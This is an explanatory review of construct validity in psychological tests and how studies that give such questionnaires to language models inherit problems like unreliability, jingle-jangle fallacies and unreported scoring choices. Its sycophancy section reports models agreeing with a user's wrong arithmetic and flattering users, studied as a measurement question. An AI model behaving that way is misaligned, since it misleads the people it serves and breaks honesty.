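# Construct validity problems in human psychology and how studies of language models inherit them

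## What it means for a psychological test to be valid, and why language models are given such tests

Psychologists use tests to estimate attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as how extraverted, anxious or intelligent a person is. A test has construct validity if its scores measure the attribute it is meant to measure, and psychologists have debated how to establish this since the 1950s. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given these tests to large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. They have reported that the models show personalities, moral values, anxieties and an understanding of other minds. The credibility of those reports depends partly on the models and partly on how valid the tests are for humans.

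### From an answer to a score

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the construct behind a score as "some postulated attribute of people" that a psychologist expects to show up in test performance. An item is a single question or statement, such as "I enjoy talking to strangers", which a respondent rates from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A questionnaire combines several items, and the score is usually the sum or average of the ratings.

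Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the usual model of one item as

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is a person's answer, and the Greek letter ξ (xi) is their true level of extraversion, which no one can observe. If the average person has a ξ of zero, α is that person's expected answer. The loading, λ, is how much the expected answer changes when ξ rises by one unit. Everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad mood, a misreading or a recent bad experience with a stranger, is included in ε. Suppose α is 3 and λ is 0.8. Someone one unit above average then has an expected answer of 3.8, and if she ticks 5, the remaining 1.2 is ε. An item such as "I keep quiet in company" has a negative λ, so the scorer reverses the answers to it before adding up the total.

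Researchers can't observe ξ, so they estimate λ from many people's answers using factor analysis, which infers a small number of hidden factors that could have produced the correlations among items. If two items depend on the same ξ and on nothing else in common, the correlation between their standardised answers should equal the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 give a correlation of 0.40. The psychologist then gives the factor a name, such as "extraversion", but a shared habit of ticking "agree" would also produce a factor.

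Developers build a test over several rounds of data collection and revision. Sühr and colleagues list the steps for a personality questionnaire: choose the behaviour to describe, propose traits, write items for a particular population, collect answers, run the factor analysis, then discard or rewrite items and collect answers again. Their example population is English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, so the resulting values of α and λ are specific to those adults.

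Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is systematic rather than noise. If answers to the strangers item and ξ both have a variance of 1, extraversion accounts for 0.8 squared, or 64 percent, of the variation in answers. Adding items raises reliability because their separate noise partly cancels. Researchers can estimate reliability by repeating the test later, comparing reworded versions, or checking whether the items agree with one another. The usual index of this agreement, Cronbach's alpha (unrelated to the α in the equation), compares the variance of the total score with the variance the total would have if the items had nothing in common. Alpha rises with the average correlation among items and with their number. Ten items that correlate at 0.30 on average give an alpha of about 0.81, and twenty give 0.90. A long questionnaire can therefore have a fairly high alpha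 even if its items are rather weakly correlated.

Low reliability limits what a test can show. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, explains that a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 caps it at about 0.63. The Big Five Inventory-2, a standard questionnaire for five broad personality traits, has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks. High reliability does not guarantee that a test measures the trait it is named for, since the systematic part of a score may come from something else. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high agreement among items can lower validity. Ten rewordings of the strangers item, for example, would have a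 high alpha but miss most of extraversion.

### Three accounts of validity

An employer can check a typing test against actual typing, but there is no direct measure of anxiety to check an anxiety test against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking such tests against theory instead. A construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from what they called a nomological network, a set of laws that relate it to other constructs and, in some cases, to things people can observe. A test is a valid measure of the construct when its scores behave as the network predicts.

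Their worked example is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. Further results show that it correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class, career aims or values, which is hard to reconcile with ambition. Together, these results provisionally support the anxiety interpretation.

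Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree and showed how to put rough bounds on it. If creativity is defined to exclude knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then at least 36 percent (0.60 squared) is probably relevant. The relevant share would therefore probably lie between 36 and 84 percent. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that when a predicted correlation fails to appear, researchers cannot tell from that result alone whether the test or the theory is wrong.

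Under the American testing profession's official rules, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score. Two educational bodies, AERA (the American Educational Research Association) and NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education), have published the *Standards* jointly with the American Psychological Association (APA) since 1966. The 2014 edition is free to download from AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*, and a committee has been revising it since 2024, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). A mathematics test may serve well for placing pupils in classes and badly for judging their teachers. Whoever proposes an interpretation has to argue for it, and can draw on the content of the items, the mental processes behind the answers, the correlations among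 items, the relations between scores and other variables, and the consequences of using the scores. Lin points out that giving a test to a new kind of respondent, such as a language model, changes what the score could mean, so the argument has to start again.

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reduced validity to two conditions. The attribute must exist, and variations in the attribute must cause variations in the scores. These conditions require more than a large λ in the equation above, because λ is only a regression coefficient and X and ξ could be related for many reasons. Children's shoe sizes increase with their vocabularies, for example, but shoe size is not a valid measure of vocabulary. A defender of networks would answer that the correlation disappears among adults, so shoe size fails other predictions too. On the causal account, correlations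 are at most evidence of validity.

These accounts often recommend the same studies for people but different ones for language models. Freiesleben (2026) compares them in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and sides with Cronbach and Meehl. He finds it unclear what it would take for a model to have reasoning or morality as an inner attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble them. Researchers who look for mechanisms inside models have mostly found narrow ones, such as those for addition or for the Golden Gate Bridge. He thinks the account of validity as argument leaves the construct too vague. Borsboom had objected that networks in psychology are too loose to determine what a term refers to. Freiesleben replies that psychologists can rarely give the same people hundreds of tests, whereas anyone can do that with a model.

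The reply answers about half of the objection. Models are easy to test, so researchers can collect many correlations, but they need another source for the laws that those correlations are supposed to confirm. Freiesleben takes the laws from human psychology, and he grants that reasoning may occupy a different place among a model's abilities than among a person's. Suppose a model's score on an anxiety questionnaire predicted how often it refuses requests. A network theorist could start to speak of something like anxiety, but on the causal account, researchers could not use the word until someone found a state in the model that varies and causes the answers. Lin makes the same point about the item "I worry about the future," arguing that human anxiety presupposes a persisting self and an experience of time, and that nobody has established either in a language model.

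### How models came to take the tests

Researchers give language models psychological tests largely for practical reasons. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) set out the field's programme, which is to study a model's inputs and outputs with the methods psychologists use on people and animals. Users encounter a model's behaviour, which is often too complex to predict from its internal workings. Companies also keep the internals of many leading models secret, but any academic can put questions to the models. Because models take instructions in plain language, an experiment written for human volunteers may need little adaptation. Machine psychologists also try to infer the abilities or strategies behind a pattern of answers, whereas ordinary benchmarks count correct answers.

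In an early study from 2023, Binz and Schulz gave the model GPT-3 problems from research on human decision-making and found some of the same biases. Other researchers tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. GPT-3 struggled with these tests, and later models did increasingly well. The decision-making biases largely disappeared in newer models. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that newer models may reason better or that the problems may have leaked into their training text, but the models' answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

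Unlike much of the field, they also preferred experiments in which a system that has the construct should behave differently from one that lacks it, with controls to rule out other causes of the same behaviour. They trusted questionnaires less, because a model's self-descriptions change with the wording of the prompt, and advised treating questionnaire results as facts about a model under one particular prompt.

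Researchers have nonetheless given language models many questionnaires. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 psychological inventories in Russian, covering 56 traits and symptoms, and found high neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotion) in almost all of them. They repeated the tests at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Scores on broad personality inventories barely changed, while scores for depression and anxiety changed more. The researchers compare this to how people's symptoms change faster than their traits. The similarity is weak evidence of anything psychological, because, as Lin notes, a model at temperature zero nearly always repeats its answers, whatever the questionnaire is about.

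Fedorinina and colleagues say that they use "psychological profile" as shorthand for a pattern of answers, not as evidence of traits in the human sense. But the scales are still labelled "neuroticism" and "depression", and readers will take those words in their usual sense. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models alongside large human samples and concluded that the models' apparent profiles result largely from the way they are measured.

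Lin sorts claims about an output like "I am anxious" into four levels, each needing more evidence than the one below. At the lowest level, the model is a tool. It might be labelling a patient's diary entry, and the researcher needs to know only whether the labels are accurate and stable. The second level, behavioural characterization, describes how the model itself responds under stated conditions. The third is human simulation, where the model's answers must match those of a specified group of people and keep matching when the wording changes. The highest is cognitive modelling, the claim that the processes inside the model help explain human thought. Most of machine psychology is behavioural characterization, and Lin argues that even at this level a psychological label needs evidence of construct validity, which a disclaimer about the label does not supply.

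### The inheritance argument

Few studies of models gather that evidence from scratch. They lean on the test's record with people, and the reasoning, spelled out, runs:

1. The test measures the construct in people.
2. The construct applies to language models.
3. The test works on models in the same way as it works on people.
4. Therefore a model's score shows how much of the construct the model has.

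This argument depends on every premise. Someone could reach the same conclusion by building and checking a test on models directly, as Sühr and colleagues recommend, but then the evidence from humans would not be part of the support for it.

A problem with the opening premise is an inherited weakness, meaning a fault that the test or its construct already has in people. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of reasoning from data on which scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item. A model's score on that test would be an impure measure of reasoning for the same reason. Such cases may be common. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

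Schimmack's title alludes to the better-known replication crisis. From about 2011, psychologists repeated many published experiments with new participants, and a large share of the effects shrank or failed to appear. The reforms that followed were mostly meant to make results repeatable, but Schimmack objects that we learn little from a repeatable result if the measure behind it is not valid.

Sühr and colleagues challenge the other two premises. They suggest that a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may well show a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot had died. Human personality constructs summarise the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives, and other regularities may matter more in a model. Even where a construct applies to models, the loadings come from a human sample and may be wrong for them. Psychologists call the property in doubt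 measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait should have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

A transfer failure occurs when a test that works on people fails on a model. Lin cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Some people do this too, but across a human sample, those who agree more with one statement tend to agree less with the other, and the scoring relies on that pattern.

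Contamination, the presence of test items, answers or published results in the training data, is the clearest example of a new problem that arises from the nature of language models. Items from the Big Five Inventory appear word for word on the web. A person may have seen a questionnaire before, but rarely with its scoring key and decades of papers on how its items correlate. Contamination can produce misleading versions of the evidence that would support the inheritance argument. Lin describes models whose answers to familiar inventories show high internal consistency and stable factors, but lose that coherence when the wording differs from the training text.

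## Too many constructs: one name for different things, different names for one thing

The inheritance argument begins with the claim that a test measures the construct in people. That wording implies that each name refers to one attribute and each attribute has one name. Psychologists have known for more than a century that both can be false.

In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described what later psychologists call the jingle fallacy, which is to conclude that two things are the same because they share a name. He called it an "unthinking acceptance of verbal equality as proof of real equality" (quoted in Lawson and Robins, 2021, *Sibling Constructs*). In 1927 Truman Kelley described the opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, which is to conclude that two things are different because they have different names. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement", according to *Detecting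 jingle and jangle fallacies* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024).

Self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a task, is a likely source of jingles. In *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) found 11 tests called "self-efficacy scale" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale" in PsycTests, the American Psychological Association's database of tests. Someone may be sure that she can pass a mathematics exam but doubt that she can give up smoking, so self-efficacy scales that ask about different tasks could rank the same people quite differently. The shared title does harm mainly when a reviewer pools the results as if all 11 tests measured one thing.

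Lawson and Robins describe a case where a jingle led to a bad conclusion. In 1996 Baumeister and colleagues treated self-esteem and narcissism as interchangeable. Relying largely on studies of narcissism, they concluded that high self-esteem goes with violence and that promoting it might be dangerous. But measures of the two typically correlate only in the 0.30s and 0.40s, and when researchers hold narcissism constant, people with high self-esteem show less aggression than others.

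Grit is the best-known suspected jangle. Duckworth and colleagues introduced it in 2007 as "perseverance and passion for long-term goals", but conscientiousness, one of the Big Five personality traits, already covered being hardworking, orderly and responsible. Scores for the two correlated at 0.77 in Duckworth's data. Lawson and Robins think researchers should unify the two literatures.

### Thousands of new constructs a year

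Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *A Fragmented Field*, combined two American Psychological Association databases that have tracked constructs, measures and studies for the past 30 years. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year and use most of the measures very few times. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in PsycTests. If each measure belonged to just one construct, at least about 33,000 constructs would have only one measure, and researchers would have no second measure to check it against.

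Elson and colleagues took their title from a joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because nobody wants to use anyone else's. They measured how fragmented test use is with normalised Shannon entropy, which is near 0 if a few tests account for almost all use and near 1 if psychologists use every test equally often. *Construct proliferation*, an online analysis by their co-author Arslan, gives 0.71 for psychology overall. In 2023 Elson and colleagues described the fragmentation as fairly constant over time, but Anvari and colleagues later found that it was getting worse.

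Almost all the heavily used tests are clinical. Researchers have used the Beck Depression Inventory and the PHQ-9, a short depression questionnaire, more than 10,000 times each. A study of language models that borrows one of these tests can draw on a long record of human results, though that record may not apply to models. Thousands of other scales are rarely used and have almost no such record.

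Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *Read my lips*, explain why the number of constructs in their field, the psychology of work, has more than doubled since 2013. A paper that introduces a construct can collect hundreds or thousands of citations, which help its authors win promotion. Research teams also respond independently to the same mood, as when different groups introduced "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining" around 2000. Experts also see distinctions that respondents don't. A specialist can explain how an item about a supervisor's ethical standards differs from one about the supervisor's ethical example, but an employee probably answers both from a general impression of the boss.

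### Testing whether two scales measure the same thing

Lawson and Robins list ten criteria for judging how far two constructs overlap. They expect many pairs to be related but not identical, and they call these "sibling constructs". Two criteria compare definitions and theories. Four concern development and causes, such as whether an experimenter can change one attribute without changing the other. Researchers check the remaining four with test scores, for instance by using factor analysis to see whether one factor accounts for the items or two are needed.

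The simplest of the statistical checks is to give both scales to the same people and correlate the scores. Noise in either scale lowers this correlation, so researchers correct for it:

r(corrected) = r(XY) / √(r(XX) × r(YY))

Here r(XY) is the observed correlation between scales X and Y, and r(XX) and r(YY) are their reliabilities. Suppose, for example, that a "determination" scale has a reliability of 0.80, a "diligence" scale has a reliability of 0.82, and the two correlate at 0.68. If two scales with these reliabilities measured exactly the same trait, they should correlate at about 0.81, the square root of 0.80 × 0.82. Dividing 0.68 by 0.81 gives about 0.84.

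After the correction, the two traits have about 70 percent of their variation in common, rather than the 46 percent suggested by the raw scores. They may still be different traits, because the other 30 percent may be exactly what the second scale was written to capture. The corrected correlation also depends heavily on the reliabilities. If both were really 0.70, it would be 0.97. Bowling and colleagues argue that most studies overlook some kinds of measurement error, such as a passing mood that affects all of a person's answers on one day, and so make redundant constructs look distinct. Measuring both traits by the same method can instead make distinct constructs look redundant. If both scales are self-reports and some people agree with everything, that habit raises the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies the increase.

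Even when the correlation between two measures is accurate, deciding whether they measure the same construct takes judgement. Measures of anxiety and depression correlate as highly as 0.70, yet Lawson and Robins would still treat the two as separate constructs on theoretical and neurobiological grounds.

Researchers can also check whether the two scales relate to other variables in the same way, by correlating each scale with the same set of outside variables and comparing the two lists of correlations. In another invented example, scale X correlates 0.50, 0.30 and −0.20 with three outcomes, and scale Y correlates half as strongly with each. An ordinary correlation between the lists would be 1. Lawson and Robins recommend the double-entry intraclass correlation, which is also lowered by differences in size and would be 0.72 here. Hyatt and colleagues found a value of −0.05 for self-esteem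 and narcissism. The largest discrepancy was in antagonism, which correlated 0.50 with narcissism and −0.36 with self-esteem.

Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends that researchers predict which scale should have the stronger relation with each outside variable. He and Mokros did this for everyday sadism and subclinical psychopathy. Aggression and the pursuit of dominance are central to sadism and more peripheral to psychopathy, so they should correlate more strongly with sadism scales. The correlations were similar, which suggested a jangle, and later studies supported that conclusion. Such tests need large samples. If two scales correlate with each other at 0.40, and with an outcome at 0.10 and 0.20, Blötner's simulation shows that 500 participants are too few to detect the difference reliably and about 950 are needed. In a smaller study, a researcher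 could easily mistake a failure to find differences for evidence of a jangle.

Researchers also disagree about how similar two lists must be. Lawson and Robins mention 0.60 as a high value, while several earlier studies required about 0.90. Blötner proposes a threshold of 1 − d/t, where t is the number of outside variables and d is the number on which the scales differ significantly. With five differences among 20 variables, the threshold is 0.75, and any similarity above it counts as a jangle. However, a study too small to detect any differences gets a threshold of 1, which no pair of scales can exceed. Blötner advises suspicion of very high and very low thresholds.

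Researchers also test whether one scale improves predictions that already use the other. A scale can pass this test without measuring anything new, because combining two noisy measures of the same trait cancels some of the noise. Suppose two scales measure exactly the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.80, and the trait correlates 0.50 with school grades. One scale alone would explain 20 percent of the variation in grades, and both together would explain about 22 percent. In a large enough sample, that difference would be statistically significant.

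These checks give mixed results for grit. In *Much ado about grit* (2017), Credé and colleagues pooled 88 samples with 66,807 people and estimated grit's correlation with conscientiousness at 0.84. Of grit's two parts, perseverance of effort was a stronger predictor than consistency of interest, and it still helped predict academic performance after they controlled for conscientiousness. Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), in *New wine in an old bottle?*, looked at narrower traits in a sample of 1,244 people. Perseverance was almost indistinguishable from productiveness, an established part of conscientiousness, while consistency of interest seemed to capture something of its own. So the more predictive part of grit was nearly the same as a trait that already had a name. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* offers some evidence that grit is distinct. Grit was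 still associated with higher income and more overtime after the researchers removed what it shares with conscientiousness.

### The labels in studies of language models

A model study that borrows human scales also inherits their jangles. If a model scored high on both psychopathy and sadism scales, the human evidence would be a reason to count one finding instead of two. The same goes for the 56 traits and symptoms in Fedorinina and colleagues' profiles of language models. Anxiety and depression, for example, overlap heavily in people, so high scores on both might come from a single tendency in how a model answers. This extrapolates from human correlations, though, and the scales may be related differently among models.

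Researchers have also coined names for model behaviour that don't come from any human test, and these too can cover different things. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, is the best-documented case. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated two behaviours that often go by that name. In sycophantic agreement, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees even though it answers 6 when asked neutrally. In sycophantic praise, the model calls the user brilliant, whether or not the claim is right. The researchers compared both with genuine agreement, where the user's claim is correct.

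They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over examples with it and over examples without it, and took the difference between the two averages as the behaviour's direction. In the early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Praise had a largely separate direction throughout the network. By adding one of these directions to the activations as the model wrote, the researchers could raise or lower that behaviour while leaving the others nearly unchanged. The pattern held in several models. Training a model to stop endorsing wrong answers may therefore not reduce its flattery.

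In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) used people's ratings to reach a different view of what "sycophancy" means. Across three samples, 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The eight items in the final scale formed three factors, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The factors correlated at 0.27 to 0.62, and the researchers treat them as facets of one underlying construct.

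The two studies can both be right, because they use different standards of evidence for whether sycophancy is one thing. Under Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity, behaviours that researchers can switch on and off separately are unlikely to reflect a single attribute. Someone who follows Cronbach and Meehl could still find "sycophancy" useful if the behaviours tend to occur together and predict similar things.

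But the scores aren't interchangeable. If a chatbot cheerfully confirms a user's correct claim that 18 − 12 is 6, that is genuine agreement by Vennemeyer and colleagues' definition. On Rehani and colleagues' scale, the chatbot would get points for supporting the user's viewpoint and for being enthusiastic. This follows from the wording of the two measures, and an experiment would be needed to measure how often they diverge in practice. Rehani and colleagues also dropped their items about sincerity, which had caused statistical problems, although several dictionaries include insincerity in their definitions of sycophancy.

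There are signs of jangles here too. Rehani and colleagues found that chatbots rated as sycophantic were also consistently rated as empathetic, and they suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic. Or raters may have formed one general impression of a chatbot's friendliness and used it to answer both sets of questions, as employees may do when rating their supervisors. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), a preliminary study of small models, found that the direction for sycophancy was most similar to the one for extraversion, although the name might suggest agreeableness. Sycophancy may also overlap with deception. A model that knows the answer is 6 and says 5 to please the user would meet some definitions of both, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the two are related.

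Jingles also affect tests of ability, perhaps including the various tasks called "theory of mind". *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) examines tests of coreference, in which a system must work out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Three standard datasets define coreference in subtly different ways, and the ranking of systems changes with the evaluation. A system trained on one dataset may do badly on another because it has learned a different definition, even if its grasp of language is no worse.

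People also confuse the terms "jingle" and "jangle." *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) reviews 17 papers that use language-model representations of text to measure social attributes such as bias or ideology. Only one fully established that its measure agreed with an independent measure. So two papers could both report "bias" while measuring different mixtures of things. *The Proxy Presumption* calls this a jangle, but it is a jingle by Thorndike's and Kelley's definitions.

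### The case for keeping many measures

Bowling and colleagues call for a temporary moratorium on new constructs in the psychology of work. Elson and colleagues instead want journals to require anyone proposing a new measure to show, in a separate sample, that it isn't redundant. Researchers also often change existing scales without reporting it, and Elson and colleagues want them to justify any changes.

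In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) reply that there are often good reasons to have several measures. A test may need new wording for a different language or age group. Psychologists also hold rival theories of psychopathy, and a single questionnaire could not represent them all. And if a finding is about a construct, it should hold when researchers use a different measure of it, which they can check only if more than one exists. Iliescu and colleagues point to general mental ability, for which psychologists have built many tests. The tests largely agree with one another, which is among the best evidence that they measure something real.

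The example is good, but it depends on researchers having compared the tests. Anvari and colleagues found that psychologists use most measures very few times, which suggests that such comparisons are rare. The psychopathy example also supports the other side, because the jingle fallacy is more likely if questionnaires based on different theories all report a score for "psychopathy", unless each paper specifies its theory.

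Hartman (2026) argues in *Beyond redundancy* that the debate has concentrated on jangles, where one thing has several names, because factor analysis and correlations are good at finding them. Jingles, where one name covers different things, are harder to detect. "Organisational culture", for instance, may refer to shared values, habits, symbols or employees' impressions of the workplace. Psychologists who see every problem as redundancy will merge constructs they should be defining more carefully, and may lose real distinctions.

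His argument fits the research on sycophancy well. Separate names would preserve the distinction between agreement and praise, which merging the existing measures would hide. Iliescu and colleagues' case for variety is also stronger for models than for people in one respect, because models are easy to test, as Freiesleben points out.

### Using language models to map constructs

Language models may also help psychologists sort out their existing constructs. Wulff and Mata propose using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a researcher can compare the names, definitions and items of many scales. Two scales with different names but very similar items may be a jangle. Wulff and Mata give the example of the item "I finish whatever I begin", which could belong to grit or to conscientiousness.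 Two scales with the same name but dissimilar items may be a jingle, as when one "orderliness" scale includes "I do unexpected things" and another includes "I can never find anything".

Wulff and Mata report that embeddings of personality items predicted how the items and scales correlate in human data. Researchers used these embeddings to reassign names to scales, which produced a set of personality measures with 75 percent fewer constructs. Elson and colleagues have suggested an open repository of measures that language models could search for overlap whenever someone proposes a new scale. Iliescu and colleagues, who disagree with them about much else, support the idea.

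However, the method compares wording, and similar wording doesn't guarantee the same attribute. Wulff and Mata give the example of feeling stressed and having a stress response in the hormone cortisol, which are close in meaning but may be theoretically distinct. Similar wording can also make people answer two items alike, so a match between embeddings and human correlations is weaker support than it appears. Language models learn partly from texts in which psychologists have used the confused labels, and Wulff and Mata accept that the maps will reflect biases in the training data. They want experts to debate the results before merging anything. Hartman would treat the maps as a source of hypotheses, and Hanfstingl and colleagues say researchers also need to compare theories, study designs and results.

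Researchers could use the same maps to compare the many definitions of sycophancy or deception in AI research before building another benchmark. Embeddings could show that two definitions differ in wording, but researchers had to experiment on the models themselves to show that agreement and praise can change separately.

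## Choices in measurement that go unreported or unjustified

Even if psychologists agreed on what each construct means, they could still score it in many ways. A researcher can include or leave out each item of a ten-item questionnaire, which allows 1,023 different totals (2^10 − 1, excluding the total with no items). Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, use this example to introduce questionable measurement practices, which they define as decisions that raise doubts about the validity of a study's measures and therefore about its conclusions. Some of these decisions are careless or dishonest. Others may be sensible, but readers can't tell because the researchers never reported or explained them.

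### Six questions about a measure

Flake and Fried want researchers to answer six questions about each measure. What is the construct, and what theory supports it? Why did they choose this measure over others? Depression alone has at least 280 scales. Which version did they use, and how did they present it? The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression has versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items, so readers can't tell from the name alone what the score covers. How did they turn the answers into a score? Did they modify the measure and, if so, was that before or after they collected the data? If they wrote a new measure for the study, why didn't they use an existing one?

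Researchers also have to choose how to score behavioural tasks. In the competitive reaction time task, a laboratory measure of aggression, participants set the volume and duration of a blast of noise that their opponent will hear. A researcher could score aggression by the volume, the duration, their product, or only the first blast. Across 130 publications, researchers scored the task in more than 150 ways.

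Psychologists already had the term "questionable research practices" for habits such as running several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. These habits mostly distort a study's statistics. They overlap with questionable measurement practices when a researcher picks a scoring method after seeing the results. If a researcher tests five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 percent. Different scorings of the same answers are correlated, so they increase the risk by less. But a questionable measurement practice can ruin a study even without selective reporting. For example, a team could publish its analysis plan in advance, recruit thousands of patients and report every result, but use a depression scale that doesn't measure depression.

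### What psychologists report, and what they leave out

Flake, Pek and Hehman (2017), in *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research*, examined 35 randomly chosen articles from the 2014 volume of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field. The articles used 433 different scales. They cited a source for 53 percent of the scales, but about a fifth of those had been modified, so evidence from the original version might no longer apply. They gave no source for 40 percent of the scales.

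Cronbach's alpha was often the only evidence that a scale worked. Researchers reported it for 73 percent of the scales with more than one item, and only one article gave a retest correlation. In 18 cases, alpha was the only justification for merging separate measures into one. Alpha is poor evidence for merging because adding items raises it even when the items correlate no more strongly. If all the items of two five-item scales correlate at 0.20, merging the scales raises alpha from 0.56 to 0.71, just above the customary minimum of 0.70.

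Flake and colleagues read only the method sections, so they may have missed evidence elsewhere. Missing evidence would also do little harm if the scales passed whenever someone tested them. Hussey and Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, checked whether they do, using data from 81,986 people who had filled in questionnaires online. The 15 questionnaires contained 26 scales, including those of the Big Five Inventory and the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale.

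Judged on internal consistency alone, 88 percent of the scales looked good, and all of them gave fairly stable scores on retesting. In 73 percent, the items grouped together as the developers intended. Hussey and Hughes then tested measurement invariance between men and women and between people above and below the median age of 27. Only one scale, Need for Cognition (4 percent of the total), passed this test and all the others. The scales did worst on the tests that psychologists report least often. Hussey and Hughes suggest that developers may have concentrated on alpha and neglected the other tests, though those tests may just be harder to pass.

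Schimmack also thinks that psychologists neglect validity, but he rejected these results. In Replication Index's *hidden invalidity of personality measures* (2019), he complained that Hussey and Hughes had ignored whether the scales correlate with measures of the same trait and diverge from measures of other traits. In *measurement invariance*, he added that they had fitted models already known to be false, so poor fit was unsurprising. The models did leave out known complications, such as people's tendency to answer negatively worded items alike. Hussey and Hughes's defence is that most researchers just add up the answers, which assumes the same simple model. That is a fair criticism of how people use the scales, but it doesn't show that the scales can't be fixed. The figure of 4 percent also depends on conventional cut-offs and on requiring a scale to pass every test.

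### The same choices in a study of a language model

Anyone who gives a model one of these questionnaires inherits the gaps in the questionnaire's record with people, and must also make choices that rarely arise with human respondents. The table lists a modest set of options for one questionnaire.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | Four paraphrases | 4 |
| Order of the answers | "Agree" first or last | 2 |
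| Temperature | 0, 0.7 or 1 | 3 |
| Presentation | One item per conversation, or all together | 2 |
| Refusals | Drop them, ask again, or count them as the midpoint | 3 |
| Model version | The current one or its predecessor | 2 |
| Scoring | The answer the model writes, or the probabilities it gives each option | 2 |

These options allow 576 versions of the study. Choosing between letters and numbers to label the answers doubles that to 1,152.

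Each choice could plausibly affect the score. If all the items are in one conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it responds to, and its later answers may stay consistent with them. Dropping refusals removes the questions the model declined to answer, which are unlikely to be a random sample. Companies also update and withdraw models, so a study that names only "ChatGPT" leaves readers unsure which model the researchers tested.

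### How much the choices can change the result

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Takemoto that had given models the dilemmas of the Moral Machine experiment. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the respondent chooses which of two groups should survive. Researchers use many such choices to estimate preferences on nine dimensions, such as people over pets or the young over the old. Oh and Demberg first repeated the study with one of the same models, LLaMa2-7B-chat, and got virtually identical results. When they then changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences almost entirely reversed.

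They traced the reversal to two problems. First, with the new labels, the model nearly always either chose (B) or gave an invalid answer, such as a refusal to choose. Second, Takemoto's scenarios did not place each kind of victim equally often in both positions, which is necessary for a model that always picks the second option to show no moral preferences. When the groups differed in size, the first option spared the larger group about three-quarters of the time, and when the choice was between people and pets, it spared the pets about as often. A model that favoured the first option regardless of content would therefore seem to prefer saving larger groups and pets, while one that favoured the second would seem to prefer saving smaller groups and people.

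The unbalanced scenarios would also be a flaw in a study of people, and psychologists routinely balance the order of options to avoid it. The sensitivity to labels is better described as a transfer failure, since few people would change their minds about who should live if an option's label changed from "Case 1" to "(A)".

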